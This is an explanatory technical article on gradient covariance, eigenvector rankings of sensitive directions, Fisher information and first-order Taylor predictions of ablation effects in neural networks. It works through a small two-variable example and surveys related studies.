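# Gradient covariance, sensitive directions and the limits of first-order predictions of ablation

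## What is gradient covariance, and what does it mean to ablate a direction?

Gradient covariance is a matrix that records how strongly a function responds, on average over some data, to small changes of its input in each direction. Engineers use it to find which combinations of a simulation's parameters matter, and statisticians use it to find which combinations of variables a regression depends on. People who study neural networks compute it for the network's input, or for the numbers inside the network, to see where the output is sensitive. Ablation is a blunter test in which the experimenter removes something from the network, runs what is left and measures how much the output changes. The two methods raise the questions of which directions matter to a network and whether slopes measured at the data can predict the effect of removing a direction entirely.

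### A network as a function of a vector

A neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers, each of which produces a new list called its activation. We can treat the layers from any point onward as a function f(x) that returns the network's output. Here x is the network's input if f includes every layer, and otherwise the activation of the layer before f.

Researchers usually ablate directions in the residual stream of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. The residual stream is the vector that each layer reads from and adds to, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes it as a shared communication channel between the layers. This vector has between 1,600 and 4,096 coordinates in the seven language models examined in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues,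 2025).

For most purposes it is enough to let f return one number, e.g., the score that a language model gives to one particular next word. A function of two variables can stand in for the network:

f(x) = 2x₁ + 0.5x₂²

Here x₁ and x₂ are independent normal variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The first term is linear, and the second is bowl-shaped, with its minimum at x₂ = 0.

The gradient of f at a point x, written ∇f(x), lists the slope of f along each coordinate, which is the change in output per unit of a very small change in that coordinate with the others held fixed. In the example, the gradient is (2, x₂). The slope along x₁ is 2 everywhere, while the slope along x₂ is 3 at x₂ = 3, zero at x₂ = 0 and negative below that. If a network has several outputs, each has its own gradient, and stacking these gradients as rows gives the Jacobian J. If the example had a second output,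 x₁ − x₂, its Jacobian would have the rows (2, x₂) and (1, −1).

A network can use combinations of its coordinates, so researchers talk about directions. A direction is a unit vector v, meaning a vector of length 1, and the component of x along v is the dot product v·x. The component along (1, 0) is just x₁. The direction (0.6, 0.8) mixes the two coordinates, so the point (5, 10) has the component 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11 along it. The slope of f along v is the dot product of the gradient with v. At x₂ = 1, where the gradient is (2, 1), the slope along (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.

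Directions inside a network can have a recognisable meaning. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) collected the residual-stream vectors that a small GPT-2 model produces at positive and negative adjectives in film reviews, then used five methods to find a direction that separates the two groups. One method subtracts the average of one group from the average of the other. The five directions had cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99 with one another (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle), and close to 0 with a random direction. The component of a word's vector along such a direction gives a rough sentiment score.

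### Covariance and eigenvectors

Variance is the average squared distance of a number from its mean. A covariance matrix extends this to vectors. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates, and its off-diagonal entries are the covariances, which measure how much two coordinates vary together. For example, the four data points (3, 1), (1, 3), (−3, −1) and (−1, −3) have mean 0 and variance 5 in each coordinate. The average product of the two coordinates is 3, so the covariance matrix has the rows (5, 3) and (3, 5).

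An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it stretches. The matrix just given sends (1, 1) to (8, 8) and (1, −1) to (2, −2), so its eigenvectors lie along the two diagonals, with eigenvalues 8 and 2. These eigenvalues are the variances of the data along those diagonals. The points are more spread out along one diagonal than the other, which neither coordinate shows on its own. When the data points are a network's inputs or activations, the covariance matrix is called the activation covariance S.

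### The matrix G

Gradient covariance applies the same construction to gradients. The outer product of a vector with itself is the table of all products of its entries: for (2, 1) it has the rows (4, 2) and (2, 1). The gradient covariance G is the average of these tables over the data,

G = E[∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ],

where E stands for the average. In the running example, a point with x₂ = 1 has the gradient (2, 1) and contributes the table above. A point with x₂ = −1 has the gradient (2, −1) and contributes the rows (4, −2) and (−2, 1). The off-diagonal entries cancel. The same happens over the full normal distribution, since x₂ averages to zero and x₂² to one, and what remains is a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1. Its eigenvectors are the two coordinate directions, and they rank those directions by mean squared slope. The activation covariance S of the same example is the identity matrix, with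 variance 1 in every direction, and gives no reason to prefer x₁ to x₂.

With several outputs one adds up the matrices of the individual outputs, which is the same as averaging JᵀJ. Trivedi and Wang (2020), in *The Expected Jacobian Outerproduct*, made this extension for classifiers, which return one probability per class. (They store gradients as columns, so the transpose sits on the other factor.)

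The matrix predates its use on neural networks and goes by several names. Constantine and Gleich (2014), in *Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo*, trace it to the statistician Samarov, who studied it for regression functions, and to Russi's doctoral thesis on simulations of chemical kinetics. They took the term "active subspace", meaning the span of the leading eigenvectors, from Russi's thesis. To estimate the matrix, they draw data points at random, compute the gradient at each, and average the outer products. If the gradient's length has an upper bound, the number of samples that guarantees a given relative accuracy grows only logarithmically with the number of coordinates, but it also grows with the square of the ratio between the largest eigenvalue and the one being estimated, so smaller eigenvalues require more samples.

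Strictly speaking, "covariance" is a misnomer. A true covariance matrix subtracts the mean before it multiplies, and G does not, which is why *Identifying sensitivity-dominant parameters via active subspaces in reduced-order modeling of fluid dynamics* (2026) describes it as the "uncentered covariance matrix of the gradient vector". The two versions differ by one term. If m is the mean gradient, then

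G = Cov(∇f) + m mᵀ.

In the running example m is (2, 0), so m mᵀ has a 4 in its first diagonal entry and zeros elsewhere. The centred covariance has a 1 in its second diagonal entry and zeros elsewhere. Centring would give x₁ a score of zero because the slope along x₁ never varies, even though f is steeper along x₁ than along x₂ at most points. Any linear function, however steep, would get a matrix of zeros. In *Discovering an Active Subspace in a Single-Diode Solar Cell Model*, Constantine, Zaharatos and Campanelli (2014) reject a rule of thumb borrowed from principal component analysis and say they are interested in the directions along which the function changes most, rather than in the variance of the gradient itself.

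The centred matrix is useful for studying noise around the mean gradient, as in *DOME* (2025), a paper on training that uses gradients with respect to a network's weights. In small batches that noise is much larger than the mean, so the two matrices are nearly equal. As the example shows, they need not be for gradients with respect to an input or activation.

G depends on the data as well as the function. Constantine and colleagues note that weighting the inputs differently changes both the eigenvalues and the eigenvectors. If x₂ had a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the second entry of G would be 9, which is larger than the entry for x₁, even though f would be the same.

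### Removing a direction

Ablating a direction v means replacing the component of x along v with a value that does not depend on the current input, leaving the rest of x unchanged, and running the remaining layers as usual. The forms of ablation differ in the replacement value.

Zero ablation subtracts from x the part that lies along v, so that the component along v becomes zero. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, did this to a direction that separates true from false statements, at every layer and word position, so that no later layer could restore it. Across five language models, ablating one direction per model flipped between 98.6 and 100 percent of the answers to simple true statements.

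Mean ablation sets the component to its average over a dataset. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between words), splits a head's output into a reference mean and the deviation from that mean on the current input. It points out that zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. If a component always lies between 4 and 6 and averages 5, mean ablation changes it by at most 1 and zero ablation by at least 4. Much of the damage from zero ablation may therefore be unrelated to the information the component carries about the input.

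Resample ablation replaces the component with its value on another input, chosen at random. The network does produce each inserted value, though perhaps never together with the other components of the current activation.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found an early sign that the choice of replacement value matters in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*. By a single direction they mean one unit of a network or a linear combination of units, and they ablated units by clamping them to a fixed value. They tested convolutional networks (a type of image classifier) trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, by ablating increasing numbers of feature maps, the grids of numbers that such a network computes by sliding one filter over the image. Clamping each map to its mean over the training set, computed separately for every position in the grid, did significantly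 more harm than clamping it to zero.

Distance alone would suggest the opposite, since the mean is the constant with the smallest average squared distance from the actual values. Morcos and colleagues remark that setting a unit to a value it rarely takes is likely to hurt performance drastically. This may explain the result, because their networks used the ReLU function, which turns every negative number into zero. Many units therefore often output zero, while a feature map frozen at its average may be unlike anything the later layers received in training. The experiment removed whole units in growing numbers, so it does not show which kind of ablation does less damage when applied to a single direction in a language model.

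Kryvosheieva and colleagues ablated the 1 percent of units in language models that respond most to a given point of grammar. Accuracy fell by 7.61 percent on average with zero ablation and by 7.88 percent with mean ablation. Across grammatical phenomena, the effects of the two forms had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999 in five of the seven models, but only 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In the five models the mean activation is close to zero, so the two interventions are nearly the same. Ablating random units lowered accuracy by 1.68 percent with zero ablation and 5.82 percent with mean ablation, so the chosen units stood out much less from random ones under mean ablation.

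Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain such gaps by separating two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the information the original value carried. Spoofing is the harm the replacement itself does, by making the network treat the input as a different one or by putting later layers in a state that never occurred in training. To isolate deletion, they searched for the constant that hurts the model least. They tested this on GPT-2-small, using sentences the model has to complete with the right name. For the median component, the loss under the best constant was 11.1 percent of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7 percent of the loss under resample ablation and 33.0 percent of the loss under mean ablation. Most of the measured damage was therefore spoofing. The mean came closest to the best constant, unlike in the image classifiers of 2018.

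Li and Janson are equally sceptical of gradients as a measure of importance. They call the approach "inherently local", even when averaged over many inputs, and expect it to give wrong estimates of the importance of components in highly nonlinear models. In the running example, the function has a constant slope along x₁ but curves into a bowl along x₂, where the slope at one point is a poor guide to the height a few units away. Ablation can move a component that far in one step.

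## Why do the eigenvectors of the gradient covariance rank directions by sensitivity?

In the running example, f(x) = 2x₁ + 0.5x₂², the gradient covariance G has diagonal entries 4 and 1, which are the mean squared slopes along the two coordinates. A short calculation shows that G gives the mean squared slope along any direction, for any function with a gradient.

### From a small step to the largest eigenvalue

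Suppose we move x a small distance ε along v. Over so short a step f is nearly a straight line, so the output changes by about ε times the slope, which is ε v·∇f(x). The change can be positive at one data point and negative at another, and to stop these from cancelling we square it before averaging. The square of v·∇f(x) equals vᵀ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀv. Since v is the same at every data point, the average only affects the outer product in the middle, and

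mean squared change ≈ ε² vᵀGv.

For the direction (0.6, 0.8) in the example, vᵀGv is 0.36 × 4 + 0.64 × 1 = 2.08. A step of 0.1 should then produce a mean squared change of 0.0208, and the exact value is 0.0216. With a step of 0.01, the predicted and exact values differ by less than half a percent.

To find the direction with the largest value of vᵀGv, we write v as a combination of the eigenvectors w₁, w₂ and so on, with coefficients a₁, a₂ and so on. The eigenvectors are perpendicular to one another because G is symmetric, so the squares of the coefficients add up to 1. If λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue, λ₂ the next and so on, then

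vᵀGv = λ₁a₁² + λ₂a₂² + …

The mean squared slope along a unit vector v is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it cannot exceed λ₁, and it reaches λ₁ when v is w₁. Among directions perpendicular to w₁, the maximum is λ₂, at w₂, and the same argument applies to each later eigenvector. Constantine and Gleich state as a lemma that each eigenvalue is the mean squared slope along its eigenvector. The sum of the first k eigenvalues is the mean squared length of the gradient's projection onto the span of the first k eigenvectors.

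Scoring coordinates one at a time can miss differences in sensitivity between other directions, such as the eigenvectors of G. If f(x) = x₁ + x₂, every entry of G is 1, so both coordinates score 1. But the mean squared slope is 2 along the unit eigenvector in the direction (1, 1) and 0 along the one in the direction (1, −1).

The ranking compares steps of equal length, so it depends on the units of x. Measuring steps relative to the spread of the data corrects this. The ranking also uses an average over the data, so it doesn't show how the sensitivity is distributed across data points. A function with slope 10 along v at one percent of the data points and slope 0 at the rest has a mean squared slope of 1, the same as a function with slope 1 everywhere.

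### An eigenvalue of exactly zero

If an eigenvalue is zero, the average of (v·∇f)² is zero for its eigenvector v. Squares can't be negative, so v·∇f must be zero wherever there is data. If the gradient is continuous and the data can fall anywhere in a convex region, the slope along v is zero throughout that region, and f stays constant as x moves along v within it. Constantine and colleagues give the extreme case, in which only the first eigenvalue is nonzero. Then f(x) = g(w₁·x), where w₁ is the corresponding eigenvector and g takes a single number, and the other eigenvector directions have no effect on f.

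The converse also holds. If f never changes along a direction v, its slope along v is zero everywhere, so vᵀGv = 0. For example, if a network's first layer passes on only ten weighted sums of the input, the gradient covariance at the input has at most ten nonzero eigenvalues, whatever the later layers do.

A zero eigenvalue is much weaker evidence of insensitivity when G is estimated from a finite sample. One hundred gradients span at most one hundred dimensions, so in a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates, the estimate has at least 3,996 zero eigenvalues even if the network is sensitive in every direction. The argument also does not cover points outside the region of the data, where an ablation may well put the activation. A small nonzero eigenvalue limits only the average response to small steps, and bounding the response to larger changes requires further assumptions about the data.

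### From regression to active subspaces

The statistician Samarov called the matrix an average derivative functional. In regression, statisticians don't know the function f and have only noisy observations of it, so they have to estimate its slopes, for instance by fitting a linear model to the observations near each data point.

Engineers have the function as a simulation, but each run may take a lot of computing time. Russi (2010), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experimental Data and Complex System Models*, wanted to replace such simulations with quadratic approximations that are fast to evaluate, but fitting one takes too many runs when there are dozens of parameters. He collected gradients at sampled parameter values and looked for a small subspace that contained most of them. For example, he plotted the peak concentration in a 34-parameter model of a cell's calcium response along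 a one-dimensional active subspace. Constantine, Dow and Wang (2013), in *Active subspace methods in theory and practice*, used such subspaces to build approximations with fewer variables. In the solar-cell model of Constantine and colleagues, one combination of the five inputs largely determines the maximum power.

Trivedi, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *A Consistent Estimator of the Expected Gradient Outerproduct*, brought the matrix to machine learning and dropped the assumption that most of its eigenvalues are close to zero. They expected a function to vary in all directions but more in some than in others, so they kept every direction and scaled the data along each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue. For a method that predicts from the nearest known examples, two points are then farther apart if they differ in a direction along which the function varies more.

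One test used an artificial function of 50 variables, a sum of sine waves with one frequency per variable. The first frequency is 50, and each one after it is 0.6 times the one before. Scaling the original coordinates according to their slopes improved the predictions, and so did using the full gradient covariance matrix. When the inputs were rotated at random, so that every coordinate mixed all the variables, the coordinate weights recovered the structure much less well. The rotation had no significant effect on the full-matrix method.

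### Several outputs

If the network returns several numbers, a small step along v changes the list of outputs by about εJv. The squared length of that change is ε² vᵀJᵀJv, so the average of JᵀJ takes the place of G. *Embedded Ridge Approximations*, a 2019 paper on physical fields, calls this average the "vector gradient covariance matrix".

Averaging the gradients of the outputs before taking the outer product makes opposite slopes cancel. For a classifier they cancel completely, because the class probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero. *Shared active subspace for multivariate vector-valued functions* (2024) compared methods that reduce the gradients to one representative vector with methods that combine the matrices, on one synthetic and four realistic optimisation problems. Summing the matrices was among the approaches that worked very well.

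Summing squares across outputs is the user's choice to treat a one-unit change as equally important in each. Suppose the running example has a second output equal to x₂. The only nonzero entry in that output's matrix is a 1 in the second diagonal position, so the sum has diagonal entries 4 and 2, and x₁ ranks first. If the user weights the second output's matrix by ten because errors in that output matter more, the entries become 4 and 11, and x₂ ranks first, even though the network and the data haven't changed.

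For functions with several outputs, Zahm, Constantine and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient-based dimension reduction of multivariate vector-valued functions*, use a matrix R to define the size of a change in the output, and average JᵀRJ. They applied this to a simulation of diffusion through a square, with 3,252 parameters that set how easily the substance passes through the material at each place. When the outputs were the solution at two points, weighted equally, the leading directions involved the material around both points about equally. With weights of 10 and 1, the directions showed far more structure around the point with the larger weight. When the output was the solution over the whole square, the eigenvalues were nearly equal, so G hardly distinguished one direction from another. When it was the solution in a small central area, the eigenvalues fell off rapidly. The number of directions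 that matter therefore depends on which outputs count and how much weight each gets.

### Probabilities, KL divergence and Fisher information

Language models and image classifiers return probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far a changed prediction is from the original. If the original prediction assigns probability p_c to outcome c and the changed prediction assigns q_c, the divergence is the sum of p_c log(p_c/q_c) over all outcomes. It is zero if the predictions agree and positive otherwise.

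Now treat the divergence as a function of the change d in x. At d = 0 it is zero, and since it can never be negative, this is a minimum and the slope there is zero too. A first-order prediction of the divergence would thus be zero for every direction. The leading term is quadratic:

KL ≈ ½ dᵀJᵀFJd.

Here J is the Jacobian of the logits, the scores that the network converts into probabilities, usually with softmax. F is the Fisher matrix of the output distribution, which measures how strongly the divergence responds to small changes in the logits. For softmax, F has diagonal entries p_c(1 − p_c) and off-diagonal entries −p_b p_c. The network's own Hessian does not appear because it is multiplied by the slope of the divergence, which is zero at zero perturbation. The leading term of the divergence is therefore second-order but requires only first derivatives of the network.

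F changes the ranking given by a plain sum of squares in two ways. First, a direction that adds the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so JᵀFJ gives it zero sensitivity. JᵀJ gives it a high sensitivity, because each of the tens of thousands of words in a language model's vocabulary contributes to the sum. Second, F gives more weight to inputs where the model's prediction is uncertain. With two outcomes, JᵀFJ is p₁p₂ times the outer product of the gradient of the difference between the two logits. The factor p₁p₂ is 0.25 when the outcomes are equally likely and about 0.01 when one has a probability of 99 percent, so the same gradient gets about 25 times as much weight when the outcomes are equally likely.

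At each input, JᵀFJ is the average of g_c g_cᵀ over the outcomes c, where g_c is the gradient of log p_c with respect to x and each outcome is weighted by p_c, the probability the model assigns to it. Averaging over the data as well gives a gradient covariance of log-probabilities. The word "covariance" is strictly correct here, because the weighted gradients average to zero at every input and there is no mean to subtract.

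Sengupta and Anastasio (2026), in *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers*, computed this matrix for networks that classify retinal scans, chest X-rays and brain MRI images. They did not average over the data, so each image has its own ranking of directions. A retinal scan of 256 × 256 pixels has 65,536 coordinates, so the full matrix would have more than four billion entries. But with C classes, at most C − 1 of its eigenvalues are nonzero. Sengupta and Anastasio multiplied the gradient for each class by the square root of that class's probability and took the dot products between the results. These form a C × C matrix with the same nonzero eigenvalues as the full matrix. Most of the computation is one backward pass per class, which computes a gradient by working back through the layers.

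They then split each image into a sensitive part, which is its projection onto the leading eigenvectors, and a remainder. In the MRI task, where they had inserted artificial bright spots into the images, the sensitive part for a small network was concentrated near the spot. They also tested replacing 1, 2 or 3 percent of the pixels with noise. Replacing the pixels with the largest values in the sensitive part damaged classification more than replacing those with the smallest values in the remainder. This difference in damage was larger than for six established methods of highlighting important pixels, in every task and for every network they compared.

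This supports the ranking only indirectly, because the test replaces pixels instead of removing eigenvectors. Two of the three tasks also have only two classes. In those tasks, the matrix has a single nonzero eigenvalue, and its eigenvector is the gradient of the logit difference scaled to length 1. Selecting pixels by the sensitive part is therefore the same as selecting them by the size of the plain gradient. The six competitors did not include the plain gradient, so these two tasks cannot show that the Fisher matrix adds anything to it. Sengupta and Anastasio restrict their interpretation to small changes. They note that the effect of a larger change also depends on its sign, on how close the image is to the boundary between classes, and on the nonlinearity of the network.

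### How many gradients does an estimate need?

The eigenvectors of an estimate of G from n sampled inputs can be found without writing out the estimate as a matrix. In *Accuracy of Response Surfaces over Active Subspaces Computed with Random Sampling*, Holodnak, Ipsen and Smith store the gradients as the columns of a table and get the eigenvectors from its singular value decomposition, a standard factorisation that also works for non-square tables.

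Constantine and Gleich suggest, as a rule of thumb, sampling n = αk log m gradients, where k is the number of eigenvalues of interest, m is the number of coordinates and α is a factor between 2 and 10. For ten eigenvalues in a residual stream of 4,096 coordinates, this gives about 170 to 830 gradients.

A guarantee costs more. Holodnak, Ipsen and Smith (2018), in *A Probabilistic Subspace Bound with Application to Active Subspaces*, proved that with probability at least 1 − δ no direction's mean squared slope is off by more than ε times λ₁, provided that

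n ≥ (8 / 3ε²) × (L² / λ₁) × ln(4r / δ).

L is an upper limit on the length of the gradient, and r is the effective rank, defined as the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one, λ₁. Ten equal eigenvalues give r = 10, and one dominant eigenvalue gives r close to 1. For r = 5, L²/λ₁ = 5, an error of 10 percent and a failure probability of 1 percent, the formula gives a sample size of about 10,100 gradients.

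The number of coordinates does not appear in this formula, so a wide network does not by itself require more samples. The effective rank r affects the sample size through L²/λ₁ as well as through the logarithm. L² is at least the mean squared length of the gradient, which is the sum of the eigenvalues, so L²/λ₁ is at least r. The sample size needed for the guarantee therefore grows at least in proportion to r, which is roughly the number of directions with substantial eigenvalues. A few inputs with very steep gradients increase the required sample size by raising L. The theorem also assumes independent samples, but neighbouring words in the same text are not independent.

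### Why the gap between eigenvalues matters

An accurate estimate of G can still have inaccurate eigenvectors. Suppose the true G is diagonal with entries 1.01 and 1, and sampling error adds 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries. The leading eigenvector turns by almost 32 degrees. If the diagonal entries are 4 and 1, the same error turns it by 0.2 degrees. When two eigenvalues are nearly equal, every mixture of their eigenvectors is nearly an eigenvector too, and a small error determines which mixture becomes the leading eigenvector.

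The plane spanned by the two eigenvectors can still be stable, as long as the next eigenvalue is much lower. For the span of the first k eigenvectors, Holodnak and colleagues bound the sine of the largest angle between the true and estimated subspaces by 4ελ₁/(λₖ − λₖ₊₁), if ε is small enough relative to the gap. Constantine and Gleich saw this effect with 28 sampled gradients of a quadratic function of ten variables. When they widened the gap between the third and fourth eigenvalues, their estimate of the three-dimensional subspace was more accurate than their estimates of the one- and two-dimensional subspaces inside it.

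Constantine and Gleich use the bootstrap to check stability without computing new gradients. They draw n gradients at random from the n they already have, allowing repeats, and recompute the eigenvectors. They do this between 100 and 10,000 times. If the subspace varies a lot between draws, the estimate is unreliable. The check cannot detect whether the original sample missed a region where the function behaves differently.

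An unstable subspace matters little if the goal is only to find sensitive directions, because directions that swap places when the eigenvalue gap is small have almost the same mean squared slope. It matters more if the goal is to interpret a particular eigenvector, because another sample might have produced a different one.

### Random probes for networks with many outputs

Each sampled input is more informative when the function has several outputs, because its Jacobian can contribute up to one direction per output. In the diffusion problem, Zahm and colleagues needed about 30 Jacobians when the output had 168 or 1,691 components, and at least 400 when it had two. But computing a Jacobian with backward passes takes one pass per output, which is impractical for a language model with tens of thousands of possible next words.

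Random probes avoid this. Each probe is a vector r with one entry per output, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The gradient of the single number r·f(x) is Jᵀr, which takes one backward pass to compute. Its outer product with itself is JᵀrrᵀJ. The diagonal entries of rrᵀ are always 1 and the others average to zero, so over many draws the result averages to JᵀJ. In the example with the second output x₂, the two possible probes (up to sign) give the gradients (2, x₂ + 1) and (2, x₂ − 1). The average of their outer products has the rows (4, 2x₂) and (2x₂, x₂² + 1), which is JᵀJ.

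For the KL version, the probe is an outcome drawn from the model's own predicted probabilities, and we compute the gradient of its log-probability. This follows from the definition Sengupta and Anastasio use, in which the matrix is an average over such outcomes. Using the word that actually follows in the text would estimate a different matrix, which agrees with the Fisher version only if the model's probabilities are correct.

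The sample-size theorem of Holodnak and colleagues also covers probes, because it applies to any independent random vectors of bounded length whose outer products average to the target matrix. L must then bound the length of the probed gradients, which can be much longer than the gradient of a single output, so the guarantee may require more samples. For a fixed number of backward passes, using a new input for each probe is better than reusing inputs, because it also averages out the differences between inputs.

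## How does a Taylor expansion predict the effect of removing a direction?

The eigenvectors of G rank directions by the response to steps of equal length, but in an ablation the length of the step depends on the data. If the component along v is usually close to its replacement value, the step is short, and the ablation has little effect even if the slope is steep. To predict the effect, we therefore need both the slope along v and the distance that the ablation moves x, which a Taylor expansion combines.

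### The change on one input

Taylor's theorem approximates a smooth function near a point by its value there, plus the slope times the step, plus half the curvature times the square of the step. For a step of length t along v,

f(x + tv) ≈ f(x) + t g + ½ t² vᵀHv.

Here g = v·∇f(x) is the slope along v, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. In *Taylor Approximations*, Grosse describes vᵀHv as measuring how fast the function curves up or down along v. The theorem also covers networks with ReLU units, except at the kinks where a unit switches on or off.

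If μ is the mean of the data and a = v·(x − μ), mean ablation moves x to x − av, a step of t = −a. The change in output is then

f(x − av) − f(x) ≈ −a g + ½ a² vᵀHv.

The first term, −ag, is the first-order prediction. In the running example, f(x) = 2x₁ + 0.5x₂², removing x₂ from a point where x₂ = 2 gives a distance a of 2 and a slope g of 2, so the first-order prediction is −4. The curvature along x₂ is 1, so the second term adds 2. The total of −2 is exact, since 0.5x₂² falls from 2 to 0. The first-order prediction overestimates the drop because it uses the starting slope for the whole step, although the slope declines to zero on the way to the mean.

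The other forms of ablation change only the value of a, which is v·x for zero ablation and v·(x − x′) for resample ablation, where x′ is the other input. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) notes that the first-order prediction is exact if the output is a linear function of the component. Resample ablation then changes the output by the slope times the difference between the component's values on the two inputs, while zero ablation changes it by the slope times the component's full value.

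For nonlinear functions, the error of the first-order prediction grows roughly with the square of the distance, so removing half of a component should produce about a quarter of the error of removing all of it. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) tests partial removal in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on eight step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems. The experimenters scaled down the residual-stream vector of one word at one layer by a fraction ε and measured the drop in the log-probability of the answer. They kept only the quarter of cases in which full removal had the largest effect. The median drop, divided by the first-order prediction for full removal, stayed within about 10 percent of ε, though individual cases could still have large errors.

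### The average squared change

To score a direction over a dataset, we square the first-order prediction and average it, which gives E[a²g²]. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance of the two factors. Since the average of a² is vᵀSv and the average of g² is vᵀGv,

E[a²g²] = (vᵀSv)(vᵀGv) + Cov(a², g²).

The matrices S and G determine the product but not the covariance, because each averages over the data separately. The covariance depends on whether points far from the mean also have steep slopes. If we use only the product, we assume that a² and g² are uncorrelated. This holds if the distance and the slope are independent, or if f is linear along v, because the slope is then constant.

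In the running example, both coordinates have variance 1, and the mean squared slopes are 4 and 1. The measured and predicted average squared changes under mean ablation are as follows.

| Method | Removing x₁ | Removing x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Running f with the component removed | 4 | 0.75 |
| Second-order expansion at each point | 4 | 0.75 |
| First-order prediction at each point | 4 | 3 |
| Product (vᵀSv)(vᵀGv) | 4 | 1 |

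Removing x₁ changes the output by −2x₁. The mean squared change is 4, and every method gives this value because f is linear in x₁. Removing x₂ changes the output by −0.5x₂². Since x₂⁴ averages 3 for a standard normal variable, the mean squared change is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. The first-order prediction is −x₂², which is twice the true change at each point only because it omits the curvature term. Its mean square is therefore 3, four times the true value.

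The gap between 3 and 1 has a different cause, the covariance of a² and g². Here a and g both equal x₂, so the function is steepest at the points farthest from the mean, and the covariance is 3 − 1 = 2. The product is closer to the truth than the pointwise prediction only because leaving out this covariance lowers an estimate that ignoring the curvature makes too high. If a function is steep near the mean and flat far away, the covariance is negative and the product exceeds the pointwise average.

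The covariance is zero for a single weight. Setting a weight θ to zero changes it by −θ on every input, so a² is constant and the first-order average splits exactly into a product. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, trained small networks on five arithmetic rules at once and scored each weight for each rule in two ways. One score was the mean squared change in output after setting the weight to zero. The other was the first-order approximation, θ² times the weight's mean squared slope. With either score, keeping only the highest-scoring weights for a rule preserved high accuracy on that rule and reduced accuracy on the others. Unlike a weight, an activation varies between inputs, so an ablation removes a different amount each time.

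Anyone who has computed the gradients for G can also multiply a by g at each data point and average the squared products. This average includes the covariance, takes almost no extra computation, and is preferable for testing one known direction. The matrices are useful for searching through all directions, because they reduce the search to finding eigenvectors.

### Signed changes can cancel

The average of the change itself, without squaring, answers a different question. To first order it is

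E[−ag] = −E[a]E[g] − Cov(a, g).

Under mean ablation E[a] is zero, so only the covariance remains. For x₁ in the running example, the slope is constant, so the covariance is zero. Removing x₁ raises the output on half of the inputs and lowers it on the other half, by equal amounts overall. For x₂, the first-order average is −1 and the true average is −0.5. The signed average therefore ranks x₂ above x₁, although removing x₁ has the larger mean squared effect. The signed average is suitable for testing whether a direction pushes the output towards a particular answer. Testing whether the output depends on the direction at all requires the squared average or another unsigned measure.

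The matrix G cannot be used to estimate the signed average, because the outer product of a gradient with itself stays the same when the gradient changes sign and contains no information about how the gradient varies with x.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) derived this split for zero ablation and estimated both terms in four language models. They ablated directions from sparse autoencoders, models trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. For a substantial share of the directions, the covariance term was larger than the product of the average amount and the average slope. They note that this can happen when a direction is active on few inputs, because its amount then varies greatly relative to its mean. The product alone can therefore give the wrong size and even the wrong sign for the effect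 of ablation.

### Removing several directions at once

Let P be the projector onto a subspace, so that Px is the part of x inside it, and let d = x − μ. Mean ablation of the subspace moves x to x − Pd, and the first-order change is −∇f·Pd. The square of this number can be written as the trace, or sum of diagonal entries, of a product of matrices:

(∇f·Pd)² = trace(∇f∇fᵀ P ddᵀ P).

If the gradient is independent of d, the two outer products can be averaged separately, and

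mean squared change ≈ trace(GPSP).

When P projects onto a single direction, this is the product (vᵀSv)(vᵀGv) again. It gives 5 for both coordinates of the running example, and the true value is 4.75.

The scores of single directions do not in general add up to the score of the subspace they span. Suppose f(x) = x₁ + x₂, each coordinate has variance 1, and their covariance is −0.9. Removing either coordinate alone gives a mean squared change of 1, but removing both gives 1 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.2. The two coordinates mostly cancel, so removing one changes f more than removing both. The scores do add up if the directions are eigenvectors of S or of G, because the cross terms between directions are then zero.

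Signed averages have no such coupling terms. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, proved this for activation patching, in which the experimenter replaces an activation with its value on another input. To first order, the average effects of replacing perpendicular parts of the activation sum to the average effect of replacing all of it. Replacing one part can have a larger effect than replacing the whole only if the remaining parts shift the output in the opposite direction.

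Tanyel and Ayvaz calculated the possible first-order effects of patching a single direction in the last activation before the output, using a film-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B. These predicted effects ranged from −2.38 to 3.40 times the effect of replacing the whole activation. When they patched the direction with the largest predicted effect, the measured effect was 3.24 times that of replacing the whole activation. A large effect from one direction therefore does not necessarily mean that the direction carries most of what the network normally passes on.

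### Rescaling and whitening

Suppose we measure x₂ in the running example in units ten times as large, so that the new coordinate is u = x₂/10. The function becomes 2x₁ + 50u², with slope 100u along u. Since u² averages 0.01, the mean squared slope along u is 100, compared with 4 for x₁, and the second coordinate now ranks first in G. The variance of u is 0.01, so the product of variance and mean squared slope is still 1, and x₁ still has the larger predicted effect.

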